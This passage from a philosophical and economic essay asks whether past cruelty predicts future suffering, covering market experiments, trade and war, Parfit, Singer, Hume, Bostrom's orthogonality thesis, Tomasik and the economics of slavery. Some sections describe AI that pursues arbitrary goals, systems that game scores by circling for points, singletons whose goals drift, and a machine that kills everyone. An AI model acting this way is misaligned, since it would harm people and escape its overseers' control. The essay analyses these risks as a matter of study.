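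Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2014) soon objected, in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, that the results supported the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, repeated the experiment and got the same main result, but added groups to find its cause. The people who decided alone had chosen once, whereas the traders had played several rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir found that the decline was explained by repeated play rather than by trading.

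That clears markets of the specific charge, but it gives little support to doux commerce, the idea that repeated dealing makes people behave better. The traders had reasons to be considerate towards each other, but the mouse took no part in the bargaining, so repetition only gave people more chances to give in.

Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, questioned the evidence from prices. They had 640 students trade in groups of ten, with a buyer and a seller dividing €21.40 whenever they made a deal. Deals harmed nobody in half of the groups, but in the rest each deal cancelled a donation of the same amount to UNICEF, enough to vaccinate 50 children against measles. Prices depended mainly on whether buyers outnumbered sellers. The falling price of mice may therefore have been due more to the two extra sellers than to moral decline.

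The students completed at least 97% of the possible trades on average when nobody else was harmed, and fewer when a trade deprived children of vaccines. Only one round counted in each group, so at most 136 deals had a donation at stake, and the experimenters paid for 43 packages of vaccine. The traders therefore still seem to have taken the money in roughly two thirds of cases. Only nine of the 320 students assigned to these groups left when given the chance after reading the instructions.

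Laboratory markets like these also make it fairly easy for a person's scruples to affect the outcome, because each person can make only one deal per round. In most real markets, a single willing seller can supply many customers, so a seller who refuses may only lose the sale to a less scrupulous competitor.

A single experiment cannot settle much when so many designs are possible. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams around the world to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, drew 50 at random, and ran the 45 that the teams delivered, with 18,123 participants in all. One team let people report their own scores on a puzzle and measured how much they exaggerated when they could win a bonus by beating a rival. Another had people compete for £10 and then asked how much of a further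 50 pence they would give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who hadn't competed would behave better only about 52 times in 100. Results varied widely between designs. Four showed clear evidence of harm and one showed clear evidence of improvement, but there was no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly. The designs also tested only competition, which is one part of commerce, and lying about a puzzle score for a small bonus is very different from committing an atrocity.

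### Market societies and trading towns

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favorable to the thesis. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared 15 societies, including foragers, herders and wage earners. They measured market integration as the share of its calories that a household bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. They gave people about a day's local wage and asked them to divide it with an anonymous member of their community.

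People in more market-integrated societies gave more. Where the share of calories that people bought was 20 percentage points higher, offers were about two to three percentage points higher. Followers of a world religion such as Islam or Christianity also tended to make more equal offers in some of the games, so markets were probably not the only influence.

Counting an earlier project, these researchers have now studied 24 societies. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a review of why some groups favour their own members more than others do, reports that the pattern holds after accounting for income, wealth, education and the threat of punishment. The review also cites a study from Ethiopia that suggests the link isn't just due to fair-minded people moving closer to markets. Customary land rights tie the 57 communities in that study to one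 place, and people there who had more contact with markets were also more cooperative. However, *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* notes that the anthropologist David Tracer found only weak support for the link.

People can be fair to an anonymous neighbour without caring about outsiders. In *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2022), Benjamin Enke looked for evidence of concern for outsiders in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about trust, kindness and moral rules that apply to everyone equally. In Greenland, Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) compared people within the same villages. Those who took part in the market economy were about as honest towards strangers as towards fellow villagers, while the others were more honest towards people from their own village.

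In *Doux Commerce*, Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz (2025) studied the United States from 1850 to 1920 and found that as places became more integrated into markets, people relied less on relatives and cooperated more with strangers. Because the study tracks change over time rather than comparing societies at one moment, it is harder to argue that the places were simply different from the start. But for much of that period, many of the same Americans supported or tolerated racial segregation and lynching, so cooperation with strangers can grow while people still disagree about which strangers deserve moral concern.

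Trust and honesty are only indirect evidence about cruelty. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), the political economist Saumitra Jha studied violence directly by comparing Indian towns that had been medieval trading ports with other towns. The ports had more mixed populations, yet they were five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims between 1850 and 1950, and still only half as prone between 1950 and 1995. Europeans had ended Muslim merchants' dominance of overseas trade two centuries before 1850, so the original incentive to keep the peace was long gone. Jha's explanation is that the merchants had set up local institutions for sharing the gains from trade, and that these survived.

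The medieval ports met both conditions for protection. Muslim merchants had connections across the Indian Ocean that their Hindu neighbours could not copy and that nobody could seize by killing the merchants. They could also take their business to another port.

Jewish traders in the Russian Empire were less secure. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (2020), Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, between 1800 and 1927. Crop failures led to pogroms only when they coincided with political turmoil, and then mainly in places where Jews dominated grain trading and lending to peasants. This fits the formula for repeated dealing. A peasant who expects to need credit next year has a reason to protect the lender, even after a bad harvest. But if the state is collapsing, next year's credit is worth little, and killing the lender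 may cancel the debt.

### Trade between nations at war and at peace

Researchers have tested Paine's claim about war many times and still disagree. Bruce Russett, John Oneal and David Davis (1998) found that countries that traded more with each other had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. Katherine Barbieri, using different measures, found little evidence that trade reduces conflict. Some of the disagreement is about cause and effect, because governments and firms also avoid trading with a country when they expect conflict with it.

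The First World War is the usual counterexample, since it broke out after decades of growing trade. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu reply that the countries that started it did not depend much on one another economically. In 1999 the journalist Thomas Friedman made a cruder version of Paine's claim, writing that no two countries with a McDonald's had fought each other since each got one. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia soon after his book appeared was an exception, as was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

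Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that governments respond more to the trade they expect than to the trade they have. A country that relies on imports and fears losing them may attack while it still can, as Japan did in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. In the notation used above, δ had fallen. Governments can also use trade as a weapon. *The Age of Economic Retaliation* (Khwanda et al., 2026) includes a case from 432 BCE, when Athens shut out merchants from Megara and helped cause the Peloponnesian War.

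Even Paine's premise that trade is cheaper than conquest has exceptions. Stephen Brooks argues that conquest has become a poor way to get rich, because modern production is spread across many countries and investors can move their money. But Peter Liberman, in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), found that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies of occupied Western Europe. Most people kept working because they had families to feed and the occupiers punished resistance brutally.

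## The claim that careful reflection leads to kindness

Some philosophers expect careful reflection to lead people to care about others, because they think cruelty involves a mistake that good enough reasoners would notice. If they are right, even slaves, prisoners and farm animals would benefit, although they have little or nothing to bargain with. Trade gives people a reason to treat others well only if those others have something to offer and can refuse to hand it over.

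Their argument has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants or believes. (Philosophers call this view moral realism.)
2. One of these truths is that suffering is bad, whoever has it.
3. Agents who reason well enough will discover this.
4. Once they believe it, they will want to prevent suffering more than they want whatever they could gain by causing it.

If all four are true, agents who reason well enough will cause little suffering, so R will be low.

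### Parfit on convergence

The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended the first three premises in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought that everyone has a reason to avoid agony because of what it is like, even someone who has no desire to avoid it. He imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has his facts right and his desires don't contradict each other, yet he seems to be making a mistake. If he is, people can be wrong about what to want, and better reasoning might correct them.

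Parfit believed that people recognise such truths by intuition, so conflicting intuitions among careful people would be a serious problem for him. The philosopher Christopher Janaway explains in *Attitudes to suffering* (2016) that Parfit responded with the Convergence Claim. This is the prediction that people would hold similar beliefs about what they have reason to do if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. The prediction is hard to test because nobody has ever met all these conditions, and a supporter can always attribute any remaining disagreement to ignorance or bias.

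Parfit claimed that suffering is bad for the person who has it, and also bad impersonally, so that other people have a reason not to want it either. He thought nearly everyone already accepts the first claim. Even people who want criminals to suffer accept it, because suffering would be no punishment if it weren't bad for the criminal. But a torturer can accept it too, and relies on it when he uses pain to get a confession. Parfit needed the second claim to turn a reasoner against cruelty, and he admitted that not everyone agrees with it, because many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The New York Review of Books quotes his own view that "no one could ever deserve to suffer".

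Friedrich Nietzsche was the hardest case for Parfit. Nietzsche wrote that the discipline of suffering had produced every improvement in humanity so far, and he mocked people who wanted to abolish it. Parfit replied that Nietzsche contradicted himself, and that the need to come to terms with his own suffering had distorted his judgement. Janaway thinks the disagreement is real. On his reading, Nietzsche held that suffering is worth wanting only when a person can grow through it and give it meaning. That view conflicts with Parfit's theory, but it makes little difference to most suffering risks, because a battery hen cannot give its suffering meaning and a person tortured to death does not grow through it.

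### Singer's escalator

The philosopher Peter Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, compared reasoning to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. The people who first kept count by cutting notches in sticks did not know that this would lead to square roots and calculus.

Singer thought ethics had developed in a similar way. Suppose a member of a tribe takes other people's nuts but lets nobody take hers. When the others ask why, she won't persuade them by saying that it benefits her, so she might say that great warriors deserve more nuts. This may be a selfish excuse, but it commits her to giving the same share to anyone who fights as well as she does, and to accepting less when her skill declines.

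So far this explains only fairness within a tribe. Its members have to justify themselves to each other, and they may all gain by ignoring outsiders. Singer answers that people can't easily stop reasoning when it stops being useful. Someone who accepts that her interests don't count for more just because they are hers can see that the same is true of her tribe's interests.

One of his examples is inheritance. In much of Europe, the authorities once confiscated a foreigner's property when he died. France abolished this practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood, soon restored it for foreigners whose own countries did the same to the French, and dropped it for them too in 1819. However, this reform cost the French fairly little. Much more money was at stake in colonial slavery, which France abolished in 1794, restored in 1802 and did not end for good until 1848.

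In a 2011 afterword, Singer added evidence from psychology. By three months old, babies prefer faces of the race they see most often, yet people almost everywhere now reject the kind of racial discrimination that South Africa practised under apartheid. The psychologist Paul Bloom concludes that reasoning must have helped people overcome the early preference. Jonathan Haidt, another psychologist, is more doubtful. He told people about a brother and sister who had sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception and with no bad effects. Most people called it wrong, gave reasons the story had already ruled out, and kept their verdict when they ran out of reasons. People evidently use reasoning to defend judgements they have already made, though this doesn't rule out change through public argument over several generations.

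In 1981 Singer did not accept premise 1, because he found the idea of moral truths that exist independently of living beings too mysterious. He still expected rational, social beings in any galaxy to tend towards impartiality. He argued that if moral views are only preferences, nobody's preferences deserve extra weight. An egoist could reply that he never agreed to weigh preferences impartially.

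Singer later became a realist, partly under Parfit's influence. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their children, which is a reason to distrust this bias as a guide to moral truth. The belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own is harder to explain this way, because acting on it would not help a person's genes to spread. They conclude that people reached this belief by reason.

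### From belief to action

None of this yet supports premise 4, because an agent could know that suffering is bad and still not care. The philosopher Michael Smith tried to close this gap in *The Moral Problem* (1994) by arguing that fully rational agents would come to share desires as well as beliefs. Sobel replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith had not justified this claim. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects his earlier account of how we can use reasoning to criticise a person's basic desires, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

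People don't always act on their moral beliefs. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the example of people who come to believe they ought to give money to charity but still don't. But if moral beliefs do motivate people strongly, people have a reason to avoid learning moral truths that would require them to make sacrifices.

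### Disagreements about facts

Even someone who doubts that there are moral truths can expect better thinking to reduce cruelty, because many moral disagreements stem from disagreements about facts. Two people may want the same things for dying patients but disagree about euthanasia because they expect different consequences from legalising it. Other disagreements stem from errors in reasoning that people would admit if somebody pointed them out. If most disagreements are of these kinds, people's basic values are already close, and better information and reasoning should bring their conclusions together.

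In the witch trials of early modern Europe, many judges believed that the accused had killed children and cattle by magic. A judge who learned that magic doesn't work would have lost his reason for the sentence without becoming any kinder. But false beliefs can also restrain cruelty. A ruler who spares his prisoners because he fears hell may kill them once he stops believing in it. And many people who eat chicken know roughly how farmers raise the birds, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation for factory farming.

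Philosophers have argued about ethics for more than two thousand years, and well-informed ones still disagree. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that this may be because the human brain is badly suited to philosophy. He compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs that can only just manage to walk on their hind legs. If he is right, their failure to agree is weak evidence about what better thinkers would conclude. Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. Bostrom's suggestion weakens the objection that philosophers' disagreement counts against convergence, but it gives no reason to expect that better thinkers would agree, or that they would agree on kindness.

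### Getting rich enough to be generous

Agents might also behave more kindly without changing their values at all, simply because they become richer. Suppose a woman gets value f(x) from spending x dollars on herself and value y from spending y dollars on others. Her total is

U = f(x) + y

She meets her most pressing wants first, so each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less than the one before. Each extra dollar she gives to others adds the same amount, because there is always somebody else to help. She will therefore spend on herself until the next dollar would add less than 1, and give away the rest.

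If she cares only slightly about others, she may not reach that point until she is spending $100 million a year. On an income of $50,000, she gives nothing and looks selfish. But if she becomes a million times richer, her income is $50 billion and she gives away 99.8% of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people with power to be millions or even billions of times richer after machines take over most work, so they could spend most of their money on doing good even if they care about it only weakly. In the notation used for West's argument, wealth raises w, the most a person would pay to avoid a harm.

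Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that very rich agents will spend most of their wealth on whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, but point out that these need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Others might want a bigger work of art than a rival's, and so want more each time the rival builds another. Ideological aims can also absorb unlimited resources.

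The formula shows how much depends on this. Add a selfish good z that never loses its appeal and brings b units of value per dollar:

U = f(x) + bz + y

If b is even slightly more than 1, the woman spends her whole surplus on z and gives nothing away, however rich she gets. Nobody could have predicted this from her behavior on $50,000, when she spent nothing on either.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also look at how much the richest people give away today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which brings in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The $50 billion is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.

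Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so giving may make up 20 to 50% of what they spend. Some may also be saving to give later. The 6% figure is therefore only weak evidence against the abundance argument, and Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it that way. They still expect rich future agents to spend a larger share of their resources on altruistic ends than people do now, but doubt that it will be most of them.

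Another difficulty would remain even if the woman gave away 99.8%. She now spends $100 million a year on herself, two thousand times her old income. If the things she buys cause suffering in proportion to their price, she causes two thousand times as much as before. Her giving makes up for this only if enough of it goes towards preventing suffering, and a donation to an opera house would not.

### MacAskill's asymmetry

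MacAskill had given a different reason for optimism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argued that people sometimes produce good things just because they are good, but rarely produce bad things just because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities were typically a means to something else or a side effect, and he suggested that sadists may partly have wanted power or status. Many people might therefore work towards the best possible future, which he called eutopia, but hardly anyone would work towards the worst. He concluded that eutopia is much more likely than its opposite, which gives some reason to think the expected value of the future (the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability) is positive. He also thought that the worst future would be worse than the best one would be good, but gave this less weight.

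Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept the asymmetry in people's motives but reject the conclusion about expected value, because most of the probability may lie between the two extremes. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and has a 2% chance, and the worst is worth −200 and has a 0.1% chance. A fairly good future worth 20 has a 38% chance, and a fairly bad one worth −20 has a 59.9% chance. The best future is then twenty times as likely as the worst, but the expected value is

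2 − 0.2 + 7.6 − 11.98 = −2.58

These numbers are invented and show only that MacAskill's conclusion doesn't follow from comparing the extremes. He could reply that people's better motives also make fairly good futures more likely than fairly bad ones.

Persson and Savulescu doubt this claim because they think it is much easier to harm than to benefit. Anyone with a car could kill many people in a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many. A living body or an ecosystem works only while many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People also favour themselves and those close to them, and may do great harm to others for a fairly small gain, or by accident.

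They add that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. The smallpox vaccine is a strong counterexample, although eradicating the disease took nearly two centuries and a nuclear war could take an afternoon. The ease of destruction is also a better reason to fear collapse than to fear a suffering risk, because a system that keeps billions of animals or digital minds in misery needs power, supplies and maintenance, and is easy to destroy.

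### What each argument would have to establish

The realist argument gives reason to discount past cruelty as evidence only if all four of its premises hold for the agents who actually have power. The moral truth these agents discover would have to cover every being that can suffer and forbid causing extreme suffering for the sake of larger benefits to others.

Defenders of the argument from factual error would have to show that most past suffering, by amount, came from people who would have stopped if they had known the facts and reasoned correctly. They would also have to show that correcting those people's beliefs would not have removed restraints that protected other potential victims.

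Supporters of the abundance argument need to show that concern for others runs out more slowly than any selfish or ideological want, at least among the agents who control most resources. That concern would also have to extend to the beings who would otherwise suffer, and prevent more suffering than the agents' increased consumption causes.

MacAskill's asymmetry cannot by itself justify giving past cruelty less weight as evidence about the future, because he thinks it was already true of the people who committed past atrocities. They rarely wanted suffering for its own sake, but they caused it anyway. An optimist would have to show that future agents will be able to get what they want without harmful means or side effects, and that they will choose to do so.

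## The view that neither intelligence nor good will rules out cruelty

West, the defenders of commerce and the philosophers of reflection expect better tools, dealings or thinking to turn powerful people away from cruelty. Their opponents believe that an agent could have all these advantages and still cause enormous suffering, because none of them determines what the agent wants. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this view.

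### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He divided reasoning into working out how ideas relate to each other, as in arithmetic, and learning from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out how much money will clear a debt, but no arithmetic can make him want to clear it. And people who learn that one thing causes another will act on it only if they already care about the cause or the effect.

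Hume also argued that desires, unlike beliefs, cannot be true or false. He thought a desire no more represents the world than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. On his view, we can call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work, and even then the fault lies in the belief. It is therefore not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to accept one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort. Hume's argument is a reason not to count on intelligence to prevent cruelty, though it gives no reason to expect cruelty.

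He thought people lose desires that rest on a mistake once they see the mistake, so he would have agreed that a judge who learned the truth about magic might stop hanging witches.

Singer's escalator of reason is harder to reconcile with Hume, who thought people often mistake calm desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, for reason because they disturb the mind so little. If so, people who seem to have reasoned their way to caring about foreigners may have been benevolent all along, and reasoning only helped them see where their benevolence applied. Someone without benevolence could follow the whole argument and remain unmoved. Hume also counted resentment among these calm desires. He wrote that when someone injured him, he often wanted that person to suffer even if he would gain nothing from it.

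### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about all possible minds, though he was mainly concerned with artificial ones. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence and its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake, can vary independently, so a mind of almost any ability could want almost anything. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, which is roughly instrumental rationality. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

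Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate whoever holds them. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Bostrom also takes no position on whether the man Derek Parfit imagined, who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, is irrational. Such a man could still be excellent at planning, which is what makes him effective.

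An agent may also have a reason to avoid reflection that would improve it, because if it changes its final goals, it will probably do less to achieve its present ones. Bostrom notes exceptions here too. Some agents might want to become more compassionate, and others might adopt the goal of keeping their promises so that potential partners will trust them.

These arguments concern what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people use Bostrom's modest claim to support a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The objection is fair, because R, the share of past cruelty that better agents would repeat, depends on which agents will probably exist, and the mere possibility of a sand-counter barely affects it. Bostrom suggests predicting a machine's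 goals from the aims of its designers or, if it is a copy of a human brain, from the person copied. Both methods require evidence about human beings, and history is some of the best we have.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung looks for evidence of the stronger claim in existing AI. Engineers can train a system to maximise almost any score, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. But Dung leaves open whether training on just any score could teach a system the much wider range of skills it would need in the real world. Dung also accepts that goals may be independent of intelligence in machines but not in humans.

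### Whether understanding suffering is enough

The main reply to Bostrom is that he defines intelligence too narrowly. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) that an agent that really understood suffering would want to prevent it.

Pearce acknowledges that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests and are aware that their victims suffer. But knowing that someone is in pain is different from knowing what the pain is like. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see somebody else touched. Pearce imagines a mind with a perfect version of this ability, which would feel everyone's pain as its own and so could not wantonly hurt anyone. By that standard, ordinary people are also a little like sociopaths, because they miss a fact about the world whenever they fail to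 feel what others feel. Evolution favoured this failure because it helped our ancestors spread their genes.

The blog Qualia Computing republished the passage in 2019 as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, and a reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that Pearce was generalising from humans. Worley thinks people feel empathy because they use the same mental processes to model themselves and others. A mind that modelled others differently could predict exactly what a tortured prisoner would say or do without feeling anything.

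The blog's author replied that a mind like that would not have the full understanding Pearce describes, but conceded that it could still take over the world. This reply preserves Pearce's claim but makes it much less useful for forecasting, because the stricter definition of intelligence lowers both R and P, the probability that minds that meet it will hold decisive power. Even a mind that felt everyone's pain might find it easier to stop paying attention to the pain than to help.

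A second reply to the orthogonality thesis relies on moral knowledge instead of empathy. Dung credits it to Olle Häggström, who argued in 2018 that a superintelligence would be moral if moral realism is true, agents can know the moral truths, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards its opposite. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so probably fewer specialists accept all three claims than either figure suggests.

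Dung replies that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. An internalist will say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and is perhaps only reporting what other people call wrong. But such a professor can still exist and behave badly. Likewise, internalism doesn't rule out a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everybody; it implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

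### Suffering without a wish for it

Indifference alone doesn't hurt anybody, so writers on suffering risks also need to explain why an indifferent agent would cause suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's general answer is that suffering may be useful to such an agent.

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, applies this view to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the machine is generally intelligent, Tomasik expects it to do science, which might include experiments on sentient creatures. It would also need a large workforce of intelligent robots to run its mines and factories, and some of them might be able to feel. The machine might therefore cause suffering, although at first sight it might seem to reduce it by leaving nothing alive to suffer.

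Baumann would class this as an incidental risk. Another of his examples is an AI system that runs many detailed simulations of people to predict how someone will behave. If the simulated people can feel, every simulation of a disaster hurts them. Buhler raised this sort of use for suffering as an objection to West. Baumann also notes that evolution made pain part of how animals learn, so the most efficient artificial learners might have something like it. That is speculative, because nobody knows whether a negative signal in a learning program would have to feel like anything.

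In an agential risk, somebody wants to do harm. Baumann gives retribution as one motive and points to the extraordinarily cruel punishments that governments have inflicted on criminals. A future government with the same attitude could make a punishment last far longer or apply it to many more people.

One natural risk is that wild animals suffer on many other planets as they do on Earth. Baumann worries least about this class of risk, because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. If people took wild animals to other planets, he would call the resulting suffering incidental, since people would have caused it. Efficient technology and trade give nobody a reason to rescue wild animals, so ending natural suffering depends on somebody caring enough to act.

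Baumann stresses that these scenarios are informed guesses and may account for only a small part of the danger. A medieval scholar could not have predicted the atomic bomb. But unknown developments might also prevent suffering, so our ignorance does not by itself favour pessimism.

### Tomasik on whether human values will last

Tomasik doubts that human values, good or bad, will steer the future. One reason, which he takes from Bostrom, is that people spend time on fun, leisure and relationships, and a rival that devotes everything to growth might outcompete them. Preventing this would probably take what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agent or government powerful enough to control how everyone else develops.

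A singleton might have the wrong goals because its designers made a mistake or cared only about their own gain. Even with the right goals, it might lose them as it repeatedly redesigned itself. Caspar Oesterheld has suggested that expected competition from aliens could make this worse, since a singleton in a hurry might build stronger successors without checking that they shared its goals.

Tomasik therefore thinks human values will prevail only if there is a singleton, it is not a blind optimiser, it keeps its values stable, and its designers care about human values. He gives no probabilities for these conditions. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%. But people can divide almost any outcome into enough conditions to make it look unlikely, and there may be other routes to a humane future. The loss of human values also wouldn't necessarily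 mean more suffering, since agents with other values might have no use for minds that feel.

Tomasik also doesn't expect a superintelligence to prevent cruelty by discovering moral truth. He doubts that moral truth exists, and questions whether a superintelligence would care about it if it did. He points out that brilliant people eat meat while knowing that it causes suffering. Pearce could reply that they know this only in the abstract.

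Even if humans or their descendants stay in control, Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that settling space will cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers could certainly take Earth's animals with them, whereas nobody has found the suffering animals on other planets that optimists hope settlers would rescue. Settlers could also capture much more of a star's energy than living things on a planet do and use it to run far more minds. Unless very few of those minds suffered, total suffering would rise.

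The 70% estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it ignores happiness. It also covers any net increase in suffering, however small, so the probability of a suffering risk could be much lower.

### Anthis's list of arguments

In a 2022 essay, Jacy Reese Anthis tried to list the arguments about whether human survival and expansion into space would be good overall. Six of these arguments favour a good future, six favour a bad one, and eleven could go either way.

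Several of the arguments come in opposing pairs. People mostly want good things, and technology helps them get what they want, but they also want power, status and revenge. Beings that can suffer may be able to defend their own interests, or they may be small, strange minds with no political power. Anthis counts factory farming on both sides. Nobody set out to make animals suffer, which suggests that people rarely intend harm, but people could end it and choose not to.

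Anthis lists past cruelty as one of six arguments for expecting a bad future. But he adds that the better we can reason about the long-term future, the less the record of cruelty matters compared with the reasons behind it.

Anthis then gave each argument a weight, positive if it pointed towards a good future and negative if it pointed towards a bad one. The weights added up to −7. If each extra point counts as a doubling, so that a weight of 10 becomes 1,024, the total is −410. Across different ways of combining these weights and other people's estimates, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive.

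Anthis concludes that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive, and that people who want to help the long-term future should put more effort into improving it and less into preventing extinction. The percentages describe how often different methods gave each answer, not how likely each future is. Anthis calls the weights intuitive and does not explain each one, so someone else could get a positive total from the same list. An expected value also combines happiness and suffering, so even a highly positive one would be compatible with a serious suffering risk.

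### Where the two sides disagree

The optimists and their opponents disagree on five main points:

1. **Whether cruelty paid:** West expects efficient methods to leave suffering behind, but if slavery, pain and public terror served the people who used them, more capable agents might use them too.
2. **Whether threats are rational:** Paine expected nations to see that trade is cheaper than war, while Baumann fears that some agents will threaten terrible suffering to make their opponents yield.
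3. **Whether good intentions are enough:** MacAskill takes comfort in how rarely people pursue harm for its own sake, but planners who meant well have also caused mass suffering through their errors.
4. **Whether reflection leads to kindness:** Parfit and Singer expect careful thinkers to come to care about others, whereas on Hume's view their conclusions depend on what they cared about at the start.
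5. **Whether kind agents would hold power:** the optimists need the people or machines in charge to be the improved ones, and Tomasik expects competition and drifting goals to favour others.

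## Whether slavery paid

Slavery is the main historical test of the claim that cruelty is wasteful. It lasted for centuries and caused enormous suffering, and many of the people who ran it kept accounts. If slaveholders would have earned more by hiring free workers, more rational ones might have given slavery up.

### Adam Smith on the dearness of slave labour

In Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that slaves' work seems to cost only their keep but is "in the end the dearest of any". He reasoned that people who can never own anything gain nothing by working harder, so they will eat as much and work as little as they can, and their owners can get more work out of them only by violence. As evidence, he cited Roman writers who complained that grain farming in Italy had decayed once slaves did the work.

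Garrett quotes a similar, earlier argument by Hume in *Gew gaws, baubles, frivolous objects, and trinkets*. Hume counted a slave's purchase price as a pure loss, because a master has to feed and clothe a slave and does no more for a hired servant. He also thought people work harder for fear of losing their job than for fear of punishment.

Smith thought people kept slaves anyway out of pride. People love to domineer, he thought, and hate having to persuade those they consider beneath them, so they will choose slaves wherever the law allows it and the crop can cover the expense, as sugar and tobacco could but grain could not. But Smith also reported that West Indian sugar plantations were generally far more profitable than any other farming known in Europe or America.

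Garrett points out that those profits are hard to reconcile with the claim that slave labour is the most expensive kind. Perhaps sugar was so lucrative that planters could waste money on being masters and still get rich. Garrett also suggests that Smith may have thought slavery a bad bargain for society, even though the people who profited directly from it might have earned less without it.

If Smith was right about pride, his argument gives less reason for optimism than it seems to. A planter who knowingly pays extra for the pleasure of giving orders is buying something he wants, not making a mistake, and a more rational planter with the same wants would do the same. Better reasoning would end slavery only among owners who cared mainly about money.

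### Du Pont's calculation

Five years before Smith's book appeared, the French economist Pierre Samuel Du Pont, later known as Du Pont de Nemours, tried to put a figure on the cost. Steiner and Oudin-Bastide (2016), in *Quel est le coût du travail servile ?*, set out his estimate of what one slave in the French sugar colonies cost a planter each year:

| Item | Livres a year |
|---|---|
| Interest on the purchase price | 120 |
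| Replacing the slave, who lived ten years on average | 120 |
| Upkeep | 100 |
| The driver who forced slaves to work | 42 |
| What planters would pay to stop fearing a revolt | 38 |
| Total | 420 |

Over 300 working days, this came to 28 sous a day. Du Pont thought that millions of poor Europeans earned much less and would gladly do the work for that amount. He also assumed a free worker would produce twice as much as a slave. But he wanted to abolish slavery regardless of the result.

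The economist Turgot, who soon became France's finance minister, told Du Pont he was wrong. A free worker in the islands cost six livres a day, more than four times Du Pont's figure for a slave, and Turgot thought slavery was profitable for the masters. Defenders of the planters made their own calculations. In 1777 the lawyer Emilien Petit asked who would pay to ship, house and police the European workers. He added that Du Pont had not counted what children born into slavery were worth to their owners.

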